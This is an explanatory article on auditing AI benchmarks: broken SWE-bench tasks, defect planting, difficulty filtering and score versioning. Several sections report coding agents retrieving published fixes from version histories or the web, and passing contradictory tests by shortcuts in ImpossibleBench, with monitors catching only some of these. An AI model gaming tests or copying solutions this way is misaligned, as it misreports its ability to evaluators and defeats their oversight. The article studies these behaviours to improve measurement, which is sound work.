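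A success under the benchmark's own conditions is stronger evidence. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with Yang, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first task about a week after the launch. The task was to rebuild cmatrix, a terminal animation and one of the easiest programs in the set, so this success is weak evidence about whether FFmpeg is feasible.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

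In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench's faulty tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

The first was that the tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

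- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the task didn't mention.
- In 18.8%, they checked for extra functions, as in the SymPy task.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

In one task of the first kind, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the problem description. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails at the import, before its code is tested. Adding the name to the instructions, as in the over-specification test described earlier, would quickly show that the missing name caused the failure.

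OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, where false failures are likely to be concentrated, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. The audit also left out the tasks that o3 solved consistently, so it had little chance of finding tests that accept incomplete work.

The second reason was that models had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 was given the fix and might have revealed it, a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many passes depended on that exposure.

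Further evidence came from 31 faulty tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Passing a sound task wouldn't have shown that the model remembered the fix, because it could also have passed by working the fix out.

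### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of software. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing those tasks as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

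An automated filter first analyzed the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected the code of each flagged task, ran the tests and investigated why models had failed. They did this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis.

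| | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

The reviewers found four main kinds of fault. Some tests were too strict about how the agent should write its code, some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and other instructions pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults mostly cause false failures. The fourth, tests that check too little of the requested change, causes false passes. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about this fault. The engineers reported it more often than any other, in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents reported it in 4.1%.

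The true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30%, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. If 5% of those were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to 37%. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, so it was probably better at finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept incorrect ones.

An industry article by Hyrax (2026) describes the result as a "noise ceiling" of about 70%. But the best model had already passed 587 tasks (80.3%), and the engineers considered only 482 sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they had judged broken. Weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often for 69 tasks, so they can explain at most 69 of these passes. The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks that had some other main fault. It may have inferred an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, memorized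 the fix during training, or looked it up during the test.

### Solutions that agents look up

An agent can often look up the fix easily, because SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use bugs that developers have already fixed. The corrected code may be online, and it may also be in the project's version history if the builder copied the whole history into the container.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by the company Cursor of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. An auditing agent read the attempts without being told which had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones.

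Cursor then reran the benchmark with the version history removed and internet access limited to sites that distribute software libraries. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers more programming languages.

| | Open access | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| **SWE-bench Multilingual** | | |
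| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Open access changed the ranking as well as the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 with open access but trailed it by more than four points without it. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark without open access, so comparing it with newer models under open access partly measures how readily each model looks things up.

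Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the Claude models, and Jain uses the findings to argue for private benchmarks like Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer's score fell more than any other model's on SWE-Bench Pro, and a company would not invent that result to promote its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had also seen some models copy fixes from version histories, and had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for that reason.

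Rates were much lower in an earlier study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its records of past evaluations and had people confirm the successful cases. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found two cases in which o3 had passed after reading a newer version of the code, and none for the other models. On the 40 security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a published solution and one in which o3 had.

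CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, so its counts are minimums. It also tested older models, and Jain's results suggest that lookups have become more common since. CAISI found one leak that blocking the internet wouldn't have stopped, because someone had accidentally left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file that agents could open.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an improper lookup. NIST judges this by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or knew the lookup was unwanted, so an agent that innocently reads a leaked solution still produces a false pass. NIST adds that leaks make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intended rules more closely.

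A rule against looking up the solution can be hard to apply. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench but told them not to look for the original source code. Nine language-model judges then read each attempt, and a majority found a violation in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks. They often disagreed about whether an agent was allowed to read the code of libraries the program used.

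Yang and colleagues blocked all internet access. This avoids the disputes, but they had to leave out programs that need a connection, such as a Wikipedia reader. Jain's figure of 63% comes from a single auditing agent, so it may also include debatable cases, although copying the published fix almost word for word is much less debatable than reading a library.

### Why the drop in score isn't the share of false passes

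Claude Opus 4.8 passed 637 of the 731 tasks with open access and 534 when Cursor sealed the environment, a drop of 103 tasks, or 14.1 points. If it retrieved the fix in 63% of its open-access passes, about 401 of them were lookups and 236 were its own work, so the drop in score doesn't measure how many passes were false.

The model must therefore have been able to solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. If it solved the same 236 tasks again and still failed the ones it had failed before, it also solved 298 of the 401, or 74%, without looking up the fix. Those 298 were still false passes the first time, because the tasks are meant to test whether the model can repair the fault, and it had copied the fix. A reader who judged from the drop alone would put the share of false passes at 16% (103 of 637) instead of 63%.

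The drop can also be too large. Suppose a task's tests require a function name that the instructions don't mention. An agent that finds the published fix will use the right name and pass, while one in a sealed environment may write a correct repair under another name and fail. About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so such failures could account for a noticeable part of the 14-point drop. Sealing may also cut agents off from documentation that a programmer would normally use.

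Sealing the environment doesn't remove fixes that a model remembers from training, so the sealed score of 73.0% may include some false passes as well as some false failures. The same uncertainty applies to a result from Scale AI. According to NIST, Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

To estimate the share of false passes, an evaluator has to read the successful attempts, or at least a random sample, and decide which ones used a leaked solution. The evaluator can then compare the open and sealed results for those tasks to see which ones the model could have solved without the leak. Several sealed runs are better than one, since an agent may fail a task once by chance.

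### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* uses the negative control to test the agent. It alters the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test might require 5. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means the agent took a shortcut. NIST credits the work to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic.

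The usual checks on the task also change. For the SWE-bench tasks, both the original fix and an empty change had to fail the altered tests. The team removed alterations that either one passed, 8.8% of those that changed a single expected result and 3.4% of those that added a contradictory test next to the original. Without this step, an honest solution might have passed and been counted as a shortcut. The team couldn't check the other tasks this way because they came from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems without standard solutions.

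GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered result, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The rates in *ImpossibleBench* don't measure how many passes on the original benchmarks were false. An agent can pass a sound task honestly, so it has less reason to take a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* also let agents read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, whereas SWE-bench hides its tests. The results are most relevant to tasks that are already broken, where an honest solution fails and only a shortcut or a lucky guess can pass.

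The study also tested several remedies. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero but lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them lowered those scores less and prevented some shortcuts. The effects of stricter instructions, which told the agent to stop and report a faulty test, varied widely. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, they cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, while o3 still passed 33%. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 66% with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones.

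Language models that monitored the attempts caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where agents work across many files. Monitors could therefore miss about half of the shortcuts in large projects. Because the rates depend so much on the instructions and permissions, a builder using this control should alter some of the benchmark's own tasks and run them under the same conditions as the rest.

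## Acting on flags and measuring the checks' own errors

Expert time is usually the scarcest resource in building a benchmark, so the cheapest checks should come first and remove as many faulty items as possible before anyone reads the rest. A sensible order is:

1. **Deterministic code.** Give the verifier the reference answer and the negative controls, measure answer lengths and look for duplicates. For coding tasks, run the reference solution and the do-nothing control. These checks cost so little that the builder can repeat them after every change.
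2. **Given-answer runs.** These need several model calls per item.
3. **Shortcut searches and blind solving.** These use the most computing time, and their results mean little if the verifier is broken.
4. **Expert review.** Experts read the flagged items and a random sample of the others.

An item that changes at any stage goes back to the first.

### ToolGate as a worked example

*ToolGate*, which keeps only problems that models can't solve without tools, follows this order up to the expert review. The tool is FEniCSx, a program that solves differential equations numerically. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 500 candidate problems, each with four options, a proposed answer and a script to calculate it. The candidates then went through three gates.

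| Gate | Candidates tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The script runs and gives the proposed answer | 500 | 478 |
| GPT-5.4, without the software, is right in fewer than two of three calls | 478 | 218 |
| A GPT-5.5 agent with the software gives the proposed answer | 218 | 212 |

The team later found that the position of the answer had affected the second gate's results. The proposed answer was option C in 43.9% of the 478 candidates, and GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its calls. It was right 86.0% of the time when the answer was C and 29.4% of the time otherwise. The options stayed in the same order in all three calls, so when the answer was C, the model could get it right all three times by favoring C, without knowing the answer.

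The team had kept the rejected candidates, so it could screen all 478 candidates again with shuffled options. Of the 260 that had seemed easy for GPT-5.4, 191 no longer counted as easy, while 58 that had passed the first screen now counted as easy.

Even the corrected screen probably rejects many candidates because of lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among four options gets at least two of three calls right 15.6% of the time, or on about 75 of the 478 candidates. GPT-5.4 solved 127 candidates and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 150. Both models solved 55 of the same candidates, not many more than the 40 expected if their results were unrelated. Requiring four correct answers out of five would cut the rate for random guessing to 1.6%.

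For the stricter pool, the team removed every candidate that either model had solved, which left 256. GPT-5.5, allowed to reason but not to use the software, solved 121 of those. The agent with the software then solved 130 of the remaining 135, and the team removed two duplicates, which left 128.

An audit of the 130 found that 97 mishandled FEniCSx's data layout in the same way, so they did not perform the intended calculation. All 97 had passed every gate, including the third, where the agent wrote its own solution and reached the same answer.

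Using a model from another developer would not have solved this. At least 35 of the 97 were among the 212 candidates in the original pool, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 gave the recorded answer for all but three of those 212. *ToolGate* suggests adding a gate to test for this defect. It could run with the other deterministic checks, so that experts don't have to find the same fault again.

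### Repair, drop or keep

Many flags are false alarms. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) added noise to multiple-choice questions and reviewed 30 on which several models then failed. Reviewers kept nine as possible faults and attributed the other 21 to the added noise. *TestJack* (2026), an auditing system for coding benchmarks, requires a test case that demonstrates each serious finding, so a reviewer can run the test instead of judging an argument. For the matrix item, the test case could be a correct matrix that the verifier rejects.

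An item is worth **repairing** when its intended task is clear. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. Some proposed repairs only fixed a symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern until one rejected answer passed. The team instead required the tests to accept any solution that satisfied the written task and to reject invalid ones. The tests for one task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, and the team added this missing requirement to the instructions.

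When other tasks had too little time or memory, the team raised the limit to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. If a repair made a task easier or harder, the team documented the change and did not try to restore the old pass rate.

A repair can introduce a new fault. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling may leave an error in place or add another. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a security benchmark, recommends testing a repaired task both with an input that triggers the intended software flaw and with inputs that don't.

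Reviewers should drop an item when nobody can establish what it was meant to ask, or when every available repair would stop it from testing the intended ability. They should keep a flagged item when they can explain why the flag is wrong, and record the explanation for the next audit. Failure by every model is a reason to inspect an item, but not to drop it.

The record for each check should include the versions of the item and the check, the model and its settings, the time limit, the full response, and the reviewer's decision with its reason. The builder should also keep this record for rejected items.

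### How many flags to expect

Suppose 15 of 150 items are flawed, and a check catches 80% of the flawed items but also flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 flawed items | 12 | 3 |
| 135 sound items | 13.5 | 121.5 |

The check raises about 25 flags, and about half are right. That is useful, because a reviewer who picked items at random would find a flaw only one time in ten. If only three of the 150 items were flawed, the same check would raise about 17 flags, and one in seven would be right. A check will therefore seem to get worse after the builder has fixed most of the flaws.

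The Terminal-Bench audit had similar accuracy. It caught 20 of the 28 tasks on the final list of repairs (71.4%) and missed eight. It also raised 15 false alarms, so 57.1% of its flags were right. But the audit had helped to produce that list, so the figures measure agreement with the release rather than independent discovery, as Buchanan and colleagues point out.

They got a better test by auditing 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, whose own team then reviewed all 34. The review confirmed that 12 of the 14 flagged tasks were defective. It also found a wrong reference answer, unstable grading and an ambiguous question that the audit had missed, as well as two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. A team that read only the flagged tasks could have missed these problems.

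### Planting defects

A builder can also measure a check's errors by planting defects. The builder takes items that experts have confirmed as sound, adds one defect to each of some of them, mixes these with the rest and runs the check. In the domino item, the builder could replace the correct answer with the neighbouring Fibonacci number. In the matrix item, the builder could change the verifier to accept zeros off the diagonal. The given-answer check would miss both defects. A blind solver should catch the first and a negative control the second, so the builder should report results separately for each kind of defect.

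A check that catches every planted defect can still miss real ones. A check that misses 5% of defects has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 planted ones (0.95⁶⁰). If a check catches all 60, the upper limit on its miss rate is therefore just under 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 planted defects with no misses.

The list of planted defects can be wrong too. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in records of agents' work. In one group, each change created two defects, but the answer key listed only one, so an auditor that correctly reported the other lost marks. The prompts also told the auditor that exactly one record or step was faulty, which no auditor would know in a real audit.

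Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about missing details in research plans, reviewers examined 50 natural and 50 planted gaps without being told which were which. They often judged both kinds realistic. A builder can run the same comparison, but defects that look equally realistic may still differ in how hard they are to find.

Some teams instead measure a check against known natural defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) counts how many of 12 defects its auditor recovers in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12, but auditing had uncovered them, so the count leaves out any defect that audits tend to miss. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) similarly cautions that its test set includes only programs that pass a visible set of tests and fail a hidden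 one, so the share its auditors catch applies to those programs and not to all the defects a model might write.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to find real faults in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, each with a formal specification that states exactly which outputs are correct. They generated a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem and ran them against the specifications that a program could execute, about 85% of them. This exposed 60 specifications that accepted a wrong output. For example, the specification for finding the first and last positions of a number in a list accepted the positions −9 and −8. At least two experts had reviewed each problem, but their main review had found only 45 faulty specifications.

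A check can also fail to run without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test of whether reformatting questions changes scores. The new formats worked in an old version of the prompt-building code but never reached the code that produced the scores. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, every format change was lost. The model would have received identical prompts, and its unchanged scores would have looked like perfect robustness. Planting a single defect that the check should catch would reveal this kind of failure.

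### Comparing flags with human ratings

In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote 16,669 benchmark questions, and automatic checks removed 10.7% of them. Two people then rated a sample of 150 questions. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of the 146 questions that received complete ratings.

The raters agreed on whether a question had a fatal flaw for 97.3% of the 146 questions, mostly because both found nearly all of them sound. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five questions, but they agreed on only one of those. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on ambiguity less often than chance would predict.

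The audit found too few flaws to show whether the automatic checks were right. Models whose questions failed the automatic checks more often also tended to have more fatal flaws in their sampled questions, with a correlation of 0.46. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.57 to 1.00, which includes a fairly strong negative correlation.

Another result suggests that the automatic checks detect real flaws. Models that had more questions rejected also wrote question sets that were worse at separating strong solvers from weak ones (correlation −0.62), but this comparison covers only six models.

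To measure a check against human judgment, a builder should have people read every flagged item and a random sample of the others. In the example with 150 items, about 125 have no flag. If reviewers read 40 of these and find nothing wrong, up to seven of the other 85 could still be flawed, at 95% confidence.

### Keeping only the items that models fail

Builders often make a benchmark harder by removing the items that current models solve. This also raises the share of broken items, and filtering with a better model raises it more. Suppose 10 of 100 items are so broken that no model can pass them. If the filtering model solves 80% of the 90 sound items, 18 of those remain, so 10 of the 28 remaining items (36%) are broken. If it solves 95%, only four or five sound items remain, and the broken share rises to 69%.

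Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 ImageNet images, using new human-assigned labels. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong, but the share rose to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of these 1,892 images were what a builder would hope to find, where the label was correct, only one object was labelled, and no classifier named anything present in the image.

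These figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived the filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. The filter removed the other wrongly labelled images because at least one classifier gave the same wrong label. The 100-item calculation assumes that no model passes a broken item, so it somewhat overstates the effect.

The same thing happens with text. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 45 examples from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labeled positive or negative. A language model had given the recorded labels of these examples very low probability, and 75% of them were wrong.

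Careful selection after the filter can probably prevent much of the damage. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, filtered programming problems this way for a benchmark on finding and repairing bugs. They started with 1,055 problems and removed those with contradictory tests or unusual grading, then those that three models could mostly solve, which left 170 (16%). The final benchmark uses 76 of these, of which 73% are rated hard. Each of the 76 has a human-written solution that passes the official tests, so none is impossible or has tests that reject every correct program. The team acknowledges that the tests could still be too weak.

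Filtering can also make a benchmark easier. Xie and colleagues needed a computer-checked proof for every program, so they excluded problems that their proof tool couldn't handle or that they couldn't prove within the time limit. The table shows the effect on problems from LeetCode.

| Difficulty | Before screening | After screening | Final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25.8% | 40.2% | 49.7% |
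| Medium | 50.5% | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Hard | 23.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% |

GPT-5.5 could write the required proof for 16.7% of the easy problems and 6.6% of the others, or 11.6% overall. With the original mix of difficulties, the same rates would give 9.2% overall. The figure for all LeetCode problems is probably even lower, because problems that nobody could prove in time are missing at every difficulty level.

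The range of topics can shrink as well. Of the 212 questions in *ToolGate*'s original pool, 210 came from two families of problems, so a high score on such a pool is evidence about those two families, not about FEniCSx in general.

A builder can limit these effects by running the validity checks before filtering for difficulty, because a broken item is harder to recognise once only unsolved items remain. Publishing how many items were removed at each stage, and why, shows readers how the benchmark has changed. It also helps to report scores on a random sample of the unfiltered items, since a model that does well on those but badly on the filtered set may be failing because of faulty items.

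### When to run the checks again

The deterministic checks need rerunning after every change that affects an item, including changes outside the benchmark. Changes to software packages, websites or other outside resources had broken 12 of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks since their release. The cheaper language-model auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so Buchanan and colleagues rely on rerunning the reference solution instead. A builder can schedule this weekly or monthly.

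A language model used as a grader needs to be retested on human-scored responses after each update. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five model updates it examined changed how strictly the models graded essays, though not always in the same direction.

Stronger models are another reason to repeat the checks, since they are better at brute-force search and blind solving and may find valid answers that the verifier rejects.

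### Keeping old and new scores apart

Repairing tasks can change scores considerably. Between versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places. Five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Someone who compared one agent's old score with another's new score could easily mistake the effect of these repairs for a difference in ability.

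*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, prevents this by giving each release a fixed list of its task files, websites, code and machine images. Corrections go into a new release, and the old one stays unchanged. Epoch AI similarly published its corrected FrontierMath problems as version 2. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) requires a new version for revised labels, but not for clarified documentation or added model results.

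What the builder can do with old results depends on what changed:

| Change | Old results |
|---|---|
| Documentation, or results for another model | Still comparable |
| Parser, verifier or reference answer | Grade the saved responses again |
| Item removed | Recalculate scores on the remaining items |
| Statement, files, tools or time limit | Run the models again |

*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, publishes a dated table of releases showing which scores are comparable. When the team corrected the benchmark's reference answer about acute rheumatic fever, it rescored the saved replies without running any model again.

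Regrading saved responses can introduce new errors, as Liu (2026) found with the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. One announced and correct update to the grader moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the new grading program failed to recognise the agent type in four saved files and rebuilt their test environment without some of the tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed them as normal results.

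Liu recommends pinning the grader's version and publishing the differences whenever a new version regrades old responses. The builder should be able to name the correction behind each changed verdict. If scores fell by 59 points and no correction explained the fall, the builder would have reason to suspect a fault in the grader before the new scores reached a leaderboard.
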